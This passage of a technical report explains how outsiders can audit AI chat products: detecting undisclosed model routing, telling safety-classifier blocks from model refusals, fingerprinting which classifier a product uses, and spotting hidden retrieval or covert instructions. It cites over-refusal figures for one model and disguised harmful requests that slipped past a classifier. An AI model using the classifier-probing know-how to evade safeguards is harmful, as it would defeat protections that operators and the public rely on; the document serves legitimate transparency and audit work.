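Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the main finding in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI was testing a safety router that could switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router decided message by message, and each switch was temporary. This trigger was broader than acute distress, the example OpenAI had given on 2 September. Turley did not explain what counted as sensitive, so his statement neither confirmed nor refuted Lex's theory.

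Turley added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but the answer may not identify the model that handled an earlier message. The router treats each message separately, so the default model may answer "Which model are you?" after a different model has handled a sensitive message. Only a user who already suspected a switch would think to ask within the sensitive message itself.

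On 3 October, OpenAI began routing the messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant, instead of the slower GPT-5 Thinking, when the user had selected Auto or a model that doesn't reason. OpenAI said in its release notes that Instant now handled distress as well as Thinking did. It again promised only that ChatGPT would identify the model when asked, but one user reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, that ChatGPT displayed a message naming GPT-5 as the model that had responded, while the menu still showed GPT-4o.

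### The safety case and the users' objection

OpenAI justifies the router by arguing that some models respond better than others to people in danger. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), mental health clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm, 39% fewer about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 42% fewer to people who seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, and the comparison doesn't cover the model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety. Still, the differences are large and give OpenAI a good reason to route suicidal users away from GPT-4o.

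Paying users objected that they had chosen one model and were getting another. They couldn't turn the routing off, and one user quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the menu of models "basically UI theater". The safety evidence doesn't address their complaint about secrecy, because OpenAI could have labeled every rerouted answer while still using the same safer model.

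Users also complained that harmless messages triggered the router, which is hard to avoid when a classifier is meant to detect something rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% show possible psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so they total at most 0.09% of messages. Suppose a router catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 messages, it would reroute at most 81 that show distress and about 999 that don't, so more than nine in ten switches would be mistakes. The real error rates are unknown, but even a fairly accurate classifier could have flagged Lex's harmless examples.

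### Switching in Codex and Claude

OpenAI used a similar system in 2026 for Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI considered GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, its first model with high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers checked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.

A week after the release, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and found that the model field of a response listed a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News thread, the same person wrote that the switching returned after they had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers could flag legitimate work. It had documented the switching, but when it published *Cyber Safety*, only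 a test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice when it happened. OpenAI expected to add notices to the other versions within days.

Some of these checks applied to whole accounts. OpenAI planned to replace most of them with checks on individual requests, but until then an innocent request from a flagged account might also have gone to GPT-5.2. The safeguards also depend on the product. For later cybersecurity models on OpenAI's endpoints, its *Cybersecurity checks* describes error messages and suspended access but does not mention rerouting. Testing an endpoint could therefore miss a router that operates only in Codex.

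Anthropic's fallbacks are more visible. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the Claude apps display a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and flagged requests about biology or frontier model development go to Opus 5. The app then stays on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists the same fallback models for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5 falls back only for cybersecurity requests.

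Text the user didn't type may cause a fallback, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and notes from earlier conversations. Anthropic also changes what triggers a fallback. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. An audit of Fable 5's fallbacks conducted in July would therefore have been out of date by the middle of August. On cybersecurity, Anthropic tightened its safeguards by training a classifier to catch a technique that had got past them, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*.

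From March 2026, ChatGPT switched paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini, a model they could not select themselves.

### Disclosed and undisclosed switching

A company can disclose that it switches models but not tell users when it switches theirs. Anthropic's app discloses both the policy and each switch. OpenAI published its policy for Codex before every version of the program showed notices. For its 2025 safety router, OpenAI announced a narrower policy in advance and told users which model was answering only if they asked. The resellers that appeared to substitute cheap models for GPT-5 disclosed neither a policy nor individual switches. Anthropic also did not disclose at first that it was misrouting Sonnet 4 requests in 2025, but it had not yet found the fault.

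If a company labels each answer with a model name, an investigator can start with the labels, although they may be wrong. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, one user reported that the same message was labeled GPT-5.5 in the phone app and GPT-5.4 on the website. An error in either display could explain the mismatch without any rerouting. If labels are missing or unreliable, the investigator needs to run an experiment.

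### Paired probing

Paired probing tests whether a particular feature of a request causes the router to send it to another model. The investigator writes two versions of a request that differ only in that feature, sends each several times, and compares the signatures of the models that answer. A signature can be a label in the metadata or a statistical fingerprint.

Lex's comparison shows why repetition matters. It used one message of each kind, and the router switched once. If the switch had happened for an unrelated reason, it would still have had a 50% chance of falling on the emotional message. An investigator could instead send five plain messages and five emotional ones. If the router switched on all the emotional messages and none of the plain ones, the chance of that pattern would be 1 in 252, given five switches and assuming emotion made no difference.

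Each message should start a new conversation, because a router may take earlier messages into account and Claude's apps stay on the fallback model after a switch. Sending the messages in random order keeps a change during the test from affecting one version more than the other. Separating the two cues in Lex's example would require four versions of the request: one with praise, one with the name Nexus, one with both and one with neither.

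Without labels, the comparison is harder because a model responds differently to different messages. One solution is to end both versions with the same short question, such as Bruckner's request for a random number between 1 and 100, and to send both to the named model's own endpoint as a control. Suppose the model on the endpoint answers "42" 60% of the time after either version. If the chat product answers "42" 60% of the time after the plain version but only 15% of the time after the emotional one, the feature has changed something in the product. The change could be a switch to another model or extra instructions that a classifier adds to the prompt. A close match with another known model's answers would be evidence for a switch.

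The investigator also has to vary whatever triggers the routing. If a company flags whole accounts, as OpenAI did with some Codex users, both versions of a prompt sent from one account will go to the same model, and the test will show no difference. Comparing accounts would reveal it. For Claude, the investigator could put the suspicious text in an attached file and keep the typed question the same.

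### Testing for a mixture of models

A provider that wants to save money might choose requests at random, with no trigger for a paired test to find. Let ρ be the share of requests that it sends to a cheaper model. If P is the distribution of the named model's answers and P′ that of the cheaper model's, the endpoint's answers follow a mixture:

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρP′

Equality tests have difficulty detecting a router that sends only a small share ρ of requests to another model. In Model Equality Testing, the expected distance between the endpoint and the reference scales with ρ², so at ρ = 10% it is only 1% of the distance for a complete swap. *API-TAIL*, which allows for many legitimate serving configurations, reports that this test had no power on one Qwen model with 200 requests, even when a substitute produced 25% of the answers.

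API-TAIL looks for individual answers that the named model would be very unlikely to write. The endpoint only has to return text, but the auditor must have the named model's weights. The auditor sends about 200 different prompts once each, then runs the answers through a local copy of the model to get the probability of every token.

The surprisal of a token is the negative of its log probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Some passages are less predictable than others, so API-TAIL subtracts the surprisal that the model would produce on average at that point. The excess-surprisal score for an answer is:

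z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of surprisal under the model's predicted distribution at that step. Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service example, with options at 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, has a mean surprisal of 0.96 and a variance of 0.56. For an answer made of four such choices, z is about −0.6 if the most likely option is chosen three times and the second most likely once, and about 3.3 if the most likely and least likely options are each chosen twice.

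A high temperature would also produce many unlikely tokens, even when every answer comes from the advertised model. API-TAIL therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and chooses the one that makes the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes most of a shift that affects all the answers, but a few answers from another model still stand out. In one test, substituting 10% of the answers raised the chosen temperature only from about 0.50 to 0.57.

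Lastly, API-TAIL counts the answers with scores above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor generates answers locally under each legitimate configuration, finds the count that honest answers exceed no more than 5% of the time, and takes the highest of these counts. In the four main tests, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200. At ρ = 10%, about 20 of the 200 answers would come from the substitute, so API-TAIL doesn't have to recognise all of them.

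The table gives API-TAIL's power when 10% of 200 answers come from a substitute model. Short answers had at most 30 tokens. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and were generated with the provider's default settings.

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
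| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

These are impressive results for a test whose requests cost less than 16 cents. The test is weakest at detecting the previous release of the same model, a substitute that customers would also find hard to notice. The two rows for that release differ greatly on long answers, so power depends on how the provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is. With 400 requests, power against the version from another provider rose to 62% on short answers and 93% on long ones, but power against the developer's version stayed at zero on long answers.

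API-TAIL's false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints. But on an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt, it raised an alarm in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. An alarm can therefore mean that a provider has added instructions without changing the model. The team created the mixtures from stored answers, so the power figures come from simulations, not from real cases of providers switching models.

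API-TAIL cannot test ChatGPT or Claude because their weights are secret. It also assumes that every request has the same chance of going to the substitute model. A router that switches models for emotional messages breaks this assumption, because the share of requests it switches depends on which prompts the auditor sends.

### Why random prompts miss rare triggers

If a router sends a share r of requests to another model, the probability that n random requests all miss that model is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 2%, an auditor who sends 100 random prompts has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of never reaching the other model, even if every answer is accurately labeled with the model that wrote it.

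Real triggers may be much rarer. OpenAI's estimates of distress imply that a router with perfect accuracy would act on at most 0.09% of messages. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard it hid in Fable 5 at launch would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the system card that Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted. That safeguard weakened the answers without switching models, but the sampling problem is the same:

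| Share of requests affected | Chance that 100 random requests miss them all | Requests needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | less than 0.01% | 29 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 0.09% | 91% | about 3,300 |
| 0.03% | 97% | about 10,000 |

A sample with one rerouted request is enough to reveal the router only if the product labels that request. Without labels, a single unusual answer among 149 would look like ordinary variation, and API-TAIL sometimes fails to detect 20 among 200.

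The calculation also assumes that the auditor's prompts resemble the requests customers send. Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, presumably those that train large models. If none of the auditor's prompts concern the infrastructure for training such models, sending more of them won't help detect the safeguard.

Choosing topics deliberately usually works better than sending random prompts. An auditor could take 50 topics from companies' published policies and users' complaints, and send ten prompts on each. If a router switches half of the requests on one of those topics, the chance that all ten prompts miss it is about 0.1%. By comparison, 500 random prompts have an 86% chance of missing a trigger that affects 0.03% of traffic. The 2025 safety router was discovered in a similar way, when people who were already having emotional conversations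 with ChatGPT looked at the metadata. The auditor can still miss a topic that isn't on the list, and prompts on any topic may fail to reveal a switch that depends on the customer's account or recent usage.

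## Did a safety classifier refuse, or did the model?

Some safety classifiers send a flagged request to another model. Others block the request or the answer, and the user sees a refusal that can look just like one the model wrote. The source of a refusal matters because a company can loosen or remove a classifier without changing the model. For example, Anthropic offers approved security professionals its models with "reduced blocking classifiers", so a safety score from the ordinary product may not apply to the version they use.

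In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to two open-weight models, Pixtral-12B and InternVL3-8B, with and without WildGuard, a safety classifier that anyone can download. Neither model gave a harmful answer with WildGuard in place, but without it Pixtral gave 45 and InternVL3 gave five. An auditor who tested the models only with WildGuard would have missed this difference.

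### Fixed wording

When a classifier blocks a request, the product often displays a prewritten message. A model usually writes each refusal from scratch, so the wording varies with the question. If 50 different requests get exactly the same refusal, a classifier probably blocked them.

A stock refusal may be a fixed message shown when a classifier blocks a request, or a sentence the model learned in training. To check, an investigator could tell the product to reply only in rhyme. If the refusals rhyme, a model wrote them. If they don't, either explanation is still possible, because a model may ignore the instruction when it refuses. Switching languages is a weaker test, since a programmer can write the fixed message in several languages.

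The investigator should count only exact matches. "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" are common in models' own refusals, so counting every similar sentence as a block would attribute some of those refusals to the classifier. Such phrases aren't even reliable for finding refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested 31 of them on 200 answers from 32 models, which two people had labelled by hand. Of the answers the phrases flagged, 93% were refusals, but they missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

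### Stop codes and empty answers

A program that calls an endpoint may get clearer evidence. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal. If a classifier intervenes, the response ends with the stop code "refusal". If a request fails a format or copyright check, the endpoint returns a 400 error. If the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. The classifier's refusal counts as a successful response, so a program that logs only errors would miss it.

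But Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about what the stop code means. In the billing guide for Fable 5, the code also covers the model's own refusals, and the company's documentation for agent software calls it the simplest way to detect when "the model declines a request". The separate category field, with values such as "cyber" or "bio", is better evidence of a classifier, but Anthropic warns that it can be empty.

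Token counts can also help. A sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation shows 412 input tokens and no output tokens. A model that refuses in its own words has to produce output tokens, so a count of zero suggests that the classifier acted before the model wrote anything. The bill may provide a similar clue, because Anthropic doesn't charge for some requests that a classifier blocks before any output, but does charge when the classifier stops an answer partway through.

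An empty answer is harder to interpret when no code comes with it. Zhang and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of disguised harmful requests, and between 82% and 93% of the answers came back empty, whatever defence the researchers had added. They attribute this to Anthropic's own content filter, which is plausible, but a software fault can also produce empty answers. Sending harmless requests in the same format would help rule out a fault.

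### Fast refusals

If a product normally takes two seconds to write a sentence but returns a refusal of the same length in a fifth of a second, the model probably didn't write the refusal. The timing should be compared with answers of similar length, because models' own refusals are often short and therefore quick. A fast refusal could also be an old one returned from a cache that stores whole answers.

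A slow refusal doesn't rule out a classifier, because one that inspects the finished answer can act only after the model has written it, and classifiers that are large language models are slow.

### Answers that disappear

In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it write part of an answer and then delete it. Fortune (2025) reported that the app produced several paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs before replacing them with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." An answer about the "Tank Man" photograph stopped at the word "Tiananmen", according to PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025). When reporters asked in Chinese whether Taiwan was part of China, the app briefly showed an answer and then replaced it with a different stock reply (RFA, *How does DeepSeek answer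 sensitive questions about China?*, 2025).

A language model can add words to an answer, but it cannot by itself erase words already on the user's screen. The deletions therefore prove that the model had begun to answer and that another part of the product removed the text. They don't prove what triggered the removal. A classifier or a list of forbidden words is the obvious candidate, but a model could also produce a hidden signal that tells the app to clear the screen.

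A word list seems to have triggered some of the deletions. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes asking DeepSeek for Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the whole answer vanished as soon as the app began to write "Liu", for the dissident Liu Xiaobo. However, a classifier that rechecks the answer every few words could also have stopped it at that point. An investigator could test this by asking about other people called Liu, a common surname, and repeating each question several times.

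Repeating each question is important because the deletions were inconsistent. NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* found that the app might withdraw its answer to a question one time and answer the same question immediately another time. A word list could still explain this, because the model phrases its answer differently each time and may not always use a forbidden word.

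The filter also wasn't the only source of censorship. When RFA asked about Taiwan in English, DeepSeek answered that the island had been part of China "since ancient times", and the answer stayed on the screen. A filter that only deletes text couldn't have produced that answer, but the app's training or system prompt could explain it.

Fortune reported that the censorship was far less consistent when people ran smaller, "distilled" versions of DeepSeek's R1 model themselves. We would expect this if some of the censorship happened on DeepSeek's servers rather than in the model. But the distilled versions are different models, trained on R1's outputs, so their training could also explain the difference. Running the full R1 weights, which DeepSeek had published, on other servers would be a fairer comparison.

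### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, erase it and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media found that typing the name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, ended the chat. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect.

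Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added three more names. It reported that ChatGPT answered normally when given the names of similar people, including a man who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and that all the names worked on OpenAI's developer endpoint. OpenAI then said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name and kept it out of responses.

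This evidence is much stronger than the DeepSeek reports. The trigger was a specific name, similar names had no effect, the endpoint behaved differently, and the company confirmed that a separate tool was responsible. Training could have taught the model to avoid a name, but a model cannot normally end a chat with an error message, and the endpoint's models would probably have learned to avoid the name too. A safety test of the endpoint would have missed this filter.

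Whether the tool checked prompts or answers is less certain. OpenAI's statement and Ars Technica's description both point to a filter on answers. 404 Media's finding might suggest a filter on prompts, but ChatGPT often repeats a name from the question in its answer, so a filter on answers could also explain it.

The tests also couldn't show why OpenAI had chosen those names. One belongs to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been in prison for bribery. Ars Technica inferred that the others were probably listed because of similar complaints, but OpenAI didn't explain the list.

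### Combining the signs

*Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) combines several of these signs into one test. It compares a product's responses to harmless and malicious prompts, checking HTTP status codes and headers, repeated or explicit blocking language, and timing.

The test uses ten harmless prompts and three sets of ten malicious ones. If all ten prompts in one malicious set get a particular message and none of the harmless prompts do, the odds of that by chance are 1 in 184,756. But a model with no classifier could produce the same split by refusing the malicious prompts itself, so those prompts were chosen to trigger a classifier without making the model refuse.

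They tried the method on 162 systems, made by combining nine classifiers, six ways of reporting a block and three models. According to Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal* (2026), an account by the security company involved in the research, the test detected the classifier in every system and raised no false alarms on unprotected models:

| Evidence | Classifiers detected | False alarms on unprotected models |
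|---|---|---|
| Status codes and headers only | 67% | not reported |
| A language model that read the responses | 86% | 33% |
| All the signs together | 100% | 0% |

Status codes could not reveal a block when a system returned the same code for blocks and ordinary answers. Timing was less reliable than the other signs because malicious prompts sometimes made an unprotected model write a shorter answer.

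The researchers then used what they had learned about each system to attribute refusals of 100 new prompts to the classifier or the model. The average F1 score was 98%.

The results are very good, but the researchers built the systems themselves. They used only three underlying models, so the false-alarm figures may be based on very few unprotected systems. A product would also be harder to test if its classifier prompted the model to write a refusal, because the refusal's wording and speed would then come from the model.

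### Identifying a particular classifier

An investigator may also want to know which classifier a product uses. AP-Test, which Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, introduced, checks for one known classifier at a time. It measures how often the classifier flags a set of test prompts when run alone (rₜ) and how often the product refuses the same prompts (r), and then calculates a match score:

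match score = (min(r, rₜ) / rₜ)²

If the classifier flags 90% of the prompts and the product refuses 45%, the score is (0.45/0.90)², or 0.25. AP-Test reports a match only when the score is above 0.5, so the product's refusal rate must be at least 71% of the classifier's flag rate.

Yang and colleagues looked for four open-weight classifiers: WildGuard and three generations of Llama Guard. For each of two language models, they built one system without a classifier and ten with different classifiers. AP-Test was right every time, whether the classifier checked prompts or answers. It was also right on 36 more systems, which covered every combination of five classifiers, or no classifier, at the prompt and answer stages.

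AP-Test sometimes ruled out the wrong classifier by only a small margin. In a test of classifiers that check answers, a system with Llama Guard 3 scored 0.44 for Llama Guard 2, just below the cutoff. AP-Test also matches derivatives, and it gave high scores for the original Llama Guard to two Aegis classifiers fine-tuned from it. A match therefore identifies a family of classifiers, but not necessarily the exact version.

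AP-Test's perfect accuracy applies only to the kind of classifier it was designed to find. Yang and colleagues excluded rule-based filters, so the method doesn't help detect a list of blocked names like ChatGPT's. They also excluded proprietary classifiers and general-purpose models that companies instruct to act as classifiers. They argue that open-weight classifiers are widespread, citing more than 335,000 downloads of Llama Guard 3 in March 2025. But download counts don't show which commercial products use it, and companies such as Anthropic have their own classifiers.

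### How much of the refusing does the classifier do?

Even when an investigator knows that a product has a classifier, the model may be doing most of the refusing. Zhang and colleagues measured the split in systems they had built. Their classifier returned one fixed sentence whenever it blocked a request, and otherwise passed the request to the model unchanged. They counted exact copies of that sentence as the classifier's refusals and used another language model to identify the model's own. The classifier's share is:

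share = classifier's refusals / (classifier's refusals + model's refusals)

They also ran the same prompts without the classifier, to see how many harmful answers it had prevented. The table shows results for WildGuard with Pixtral and InternVL3, at 100 prompts per test:

| What WildGuard received | WildGuard's refusals | Model's refusals | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | 36 or 91, depending on the model | 0% |
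| The disguised request that the user sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

WildGuard blocked 0% of the 100 requests because their harmful content was in a form it doesn't process. InternVL3 still refused 91 of them, so the product would have looked well protected by its classifier. Another classifier, which could process that content, blocked 99 of the requests, and the model refused the last one. The two products' refusal totals, 91 and 100, gave little indication of how many requests each classifier had blocked.

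The share of about 45% is the most realistic result for disguised requests, because WildGuard read what a user would have sent. In one of these tests, WildGuard blocked 28 requests, but harmful answers fell only from 57 to 48, which could be chance. InternVL3 would probably have refused many of the blocked requests anyway, or answered them harmlessly. The share therefore shows which system refused, but not how much harm WildGuard prevented.

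The 99% result could not occur in a real product, because the researchers gave WildGuard the plain request behind each disguise, which a deployed classifier never sees. They included this condition because evaluation software can make the same substitution by accident. They checked other researchers' code and found no published score that this had inflated, but found that the mistake would be easy to make. When they repeated the tests on disguised requests, the results were almost the same.

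Refusals of harmless requests can also come from either the classifier or the model. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) found that InternVL3 refused 53% of harmless requests and a Qwen model 26% when neither had a classifier. An outsider who saw only these rates might have concluded that InternVL3 had a stricter classifier. When the researchers did add classifiers, those caused the extra refusals.

An outsider cannot repeat Zhang and colleagues' exact count on a commercial product without knowing the classifier's fixed sentence. Hackett and Garraghan's method can estimate the split between classifier and model refusals, but only after the investigator has probed the product. An outsider usually can't switch the classifier off, so they can't directly see how the model would have answered a blocked request. Another version of the product can serve as a comparison only if it runs the same model.

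If the model answers a harmful request, an outsider with black-box access also can't tell whether the classifier checked the request and allowed it or never received the harmful content. Zhang and colleagues could tell because they had built the systems, and they don't claim to be able to do so for other companies' classifiers. Counting fixed refusals, as they did, also doesn't work for defences that rewrite the prompt or the answer, because these don't produce a fixed refusal.

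## Is the product looking things up or rewriting the prompt?

Retrieval layers, system prompts and rewriting components change the model's input. Users don't see the altered prompt, but they can ask questions whose answers are likely to reveal the changes.

### Asking about recent events

The quickest test for a retrieval layer is to ask about something that happened after the model's training data ends. A model trained last year can't have learned yesterday's football scores, so a product that gives them correctly has probably looked them up.

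The answer should be hard to guess. A model might name the winner of a match that had a strong favourite, but it would rarely guess the score and the scorers. The event should also be very recent, because the company may have moved to a model with newer training data. That data could include an event from three months ago, but almost certainly not one from yesterday. If the product lets users turn off web search, asking the question with search on and then off is a good check.

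A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The product may have a retrieval layer that it didn't use for this question, or the search may have failed. Hidden instructions can also interfere. In *TO OPENAI*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the company's instructions gave GPT-5's knowledge cutoff as October 2024. The developer said this made the model reject newer facts even when a retrieval layer had supplied them.

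### Planting an invented word

A more controlled test is to publish a page about an invented word and then ask the product what the word means. The model can't have memorised a page published that morning, as it might have memorised a well-known one.

In July 2025, Abhishek Iyer, a web developer and former Google employee, put an invented word and its definition on a page that no other page linked to, and submitted the page to Google. Practical Ecommerce reported that Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex returned nothing for the word, but that ChatGPT repeated the definition verbatim.

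A month later, McKenzie's *ChatGPT Is Using Google Search* described a similar test with the word "NexorbalOptimization". ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, quoted the planted page word for word, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, reproduced at least its substance. The free version of ChatGPT and Claude 4 Sonnet found nothing. Iyer had also got nothing from free ChatGPT and suggested that it used a different search engine, but it may have just searched less thoroughly. A single miss is weak evidence, because Perplexity found McKenzie's word but not Iyer's, according to PPC Land.

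Some of the models McKenzie tried made up a meaning for "NexorbalOptimization". This is easy to do, since half of the term is an ordinary English word and asking about it implies that it means something. A plausible definition is therefore no evidence that the product retrieved the page. The page should include an arbitrary detail, such as a false date or an invented person's name, and only answers that contain it should count as evidence of retrieval.

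An invented word also works as a test only for a short time. After McKenzie published the result, other sites wrote about the word, and later models could learn it from those sites.

### Did ChatGPT use Google's results?

If only one search engine has indexed the planted page, a product that finds the page is probably using that engine's index. McKenzie allowed only Google's crawler to collect the page, using robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. Bing and DuckDuckGo did not list the page, which suggested that the product was using Google's index.

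But keeping a page in only one index is difficult, because crawlers can ignore robots.txt and pages can spread without the owner's help. *What Happens When You Launch a Website Without Google or Bing?* (Yesilyurt, 2025) describes a new site submitted only through IndexNow, a service that notifies search engines of new pages. Both Google and Bing soon had some of its pages. So an investigator should check every index each time they question the product, and look in the web server's logs for visits by other crawlers.

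In *Confirmed*, Solis tracked a page that listed four software tools. Before either Google or Bing had indexed it, ChatGPT couldn't find it, while Google's Gemini fetched it directly from the site. Solis then submitted the page to both search engines. Google's tool for site owners soon listed it as indexed, but ChatGPT still couldn't find it. ChatGPT gave an answer only once the page appeared in Google's public results a few hours later. That answer named just one of the four tools, and its text matched the short preview in Google's results.

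The timing and the missing tools make this better evidence than a simple hit or miss. But Bing had crawled the page too, though it hadn't indexed it, so Google was not the only company with a copy. Solis also relied partly on ChatGPT's own explanation that it had found a cached snippet, and a model can be wrong about where its information came from. In a follow-up test, after Bing had indexed the page, ChatGPT's answer again matched Google's preview, not Bing's. But this time Google's preview was the page's own description of itself, which any crawler could have read.

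An anonymous test in *SearchGPT* had the opposite result. ChatGPT Plus could not find a page that only Google had indexed, and the browser's network log showed no request to Google. The log is weak evidence because it records only the browser's own traffic, not searches made by OpenAI's servers.

The strongest support for the Google theory came from The Information, which cited two people with knowledge of the matter who said that OpenAI had been using Google results scraped from the web. Palazzolo, in *Meet the Google-Scraping Startup Used by ChatGPT, Cursor and Perplexity*, named the supplier as SerpApi, a company in Texas. The planted pages could identify the index but not the company supplying the results. If Perplexity was also getting Google results from SerpApi, that would explain how it found McKenzie's page. OpenAI had asked Google for access to its results in 2024 and Google refused,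 according to Search Engine World's *We Have A new Chapter in the Saga of OpenAI*.

Later, whole ChatGPT prompts turned up in Google Search Console, which shows site owners the searches that led people to their pages. TechSpot took this as a strong sign that ChatGPT was running live Google searches. The leak also exposed a component that normally reduces a prompt to a few search terms. Jason Packer, an analytics consultant, concluded that it had instead been passing on the entire prompt. heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reported that OpenAI admitted a temporary fault affecting a small number of searches but would not confirm the rest.

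Together, this makes it very likely that ChatGPT Plus drew on Google results in mid-2025. OpenAI may have changed its suppliers since.

### Comparing a product with similar systems

Helm and colleagues tested a way to tell whether a chatbot can read private documents, which planted web pages can't reveal. They used 120 customer-service chatbots for a fictional company. All 120 ran on the same small model and could search the company's public documents. Half could also search confidential finance documents, personnel documents or both. Because the company was fictional, the model could not have learned its secrets in training.

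The method asks the chatbots the same questions and places those with similar answers close together on a map. A classifier then learns which regions of the map contain chatbots with access to the confidential documents. Training the classifier requires chatbots whose access is already known.

The discriminative factorization, the mathematical idea behind the method, describes how much a question helps. For two systems and a question q:

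squared distance between answers = α₁(q) × φ₁ + α₂(q) × φ₂ + …

Each φ measures how much the two systems differ in one respect, such as access to finance documents, and α measures how strongly the question brings out that difference, from 0 to 1. If φ is 0.5 for finance access, a question about revenue forecasts with an α of 0.8 adds 0.4 to the squared distance, while a question about the company's products with an α of 0.02 adds 0.01. The method estimates α by looking for questions on which the same pairs of systems keep giving different answers, so the auditor doesn't have to know in advance which topics matter.

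In a second task, the researchers looked for a covert instruction. They gave 100 copies of one model different system prompts, half of which included a sentence telling the model to prefer "time-tested, natural approaches" when giving advice. They then asked for ordinary recommendations on subjects such as dinner recipes and household budgets, avoiding words like "organic" that might trigger the bias.

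The table shows how often a standard classifier was wrong when the researchers chose relevant questions. Guessing would be wrong half the time.

| Questions | Access to confidential documents | Covert instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 39% |
| 5 | 5% | 33% |
| 10 | 1% | 25% |
| 25 | 0% | 13% |
| 100 | 0% | 4% |

A single specific figure in an answer may reveal that a chatbot has access to confidential documents, whereas a mild preference for natural remedies only becomes clear over many answers. On the document task, ten questions selected by the method brought the error close to zero. With questions the method had rated uninformative, the error was still above 10% after about 20.

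This method is hard to use on a commercial product, mainly because an outsider would have to build dozens of labelled imitations, preferably on the same model. Any other difference between the imitations and the real product could mislead the classifier. The covert-instruction test was also somewhat artificial, because the other 50 prompts explicitly told the model to be neutral, which most real prompts don't. The method seems better suited to a company that checks its own chatbots. Such a company could also plant an invented fact in the confidential documents and see which chatbots repeat it.

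### Slants across unrelated questions

Some hidden instructions are obvious from a few answers, as when Grok brought up South African politics when asked about baseball. Others change every answer slightly, and each answer looks reasonable by itself.

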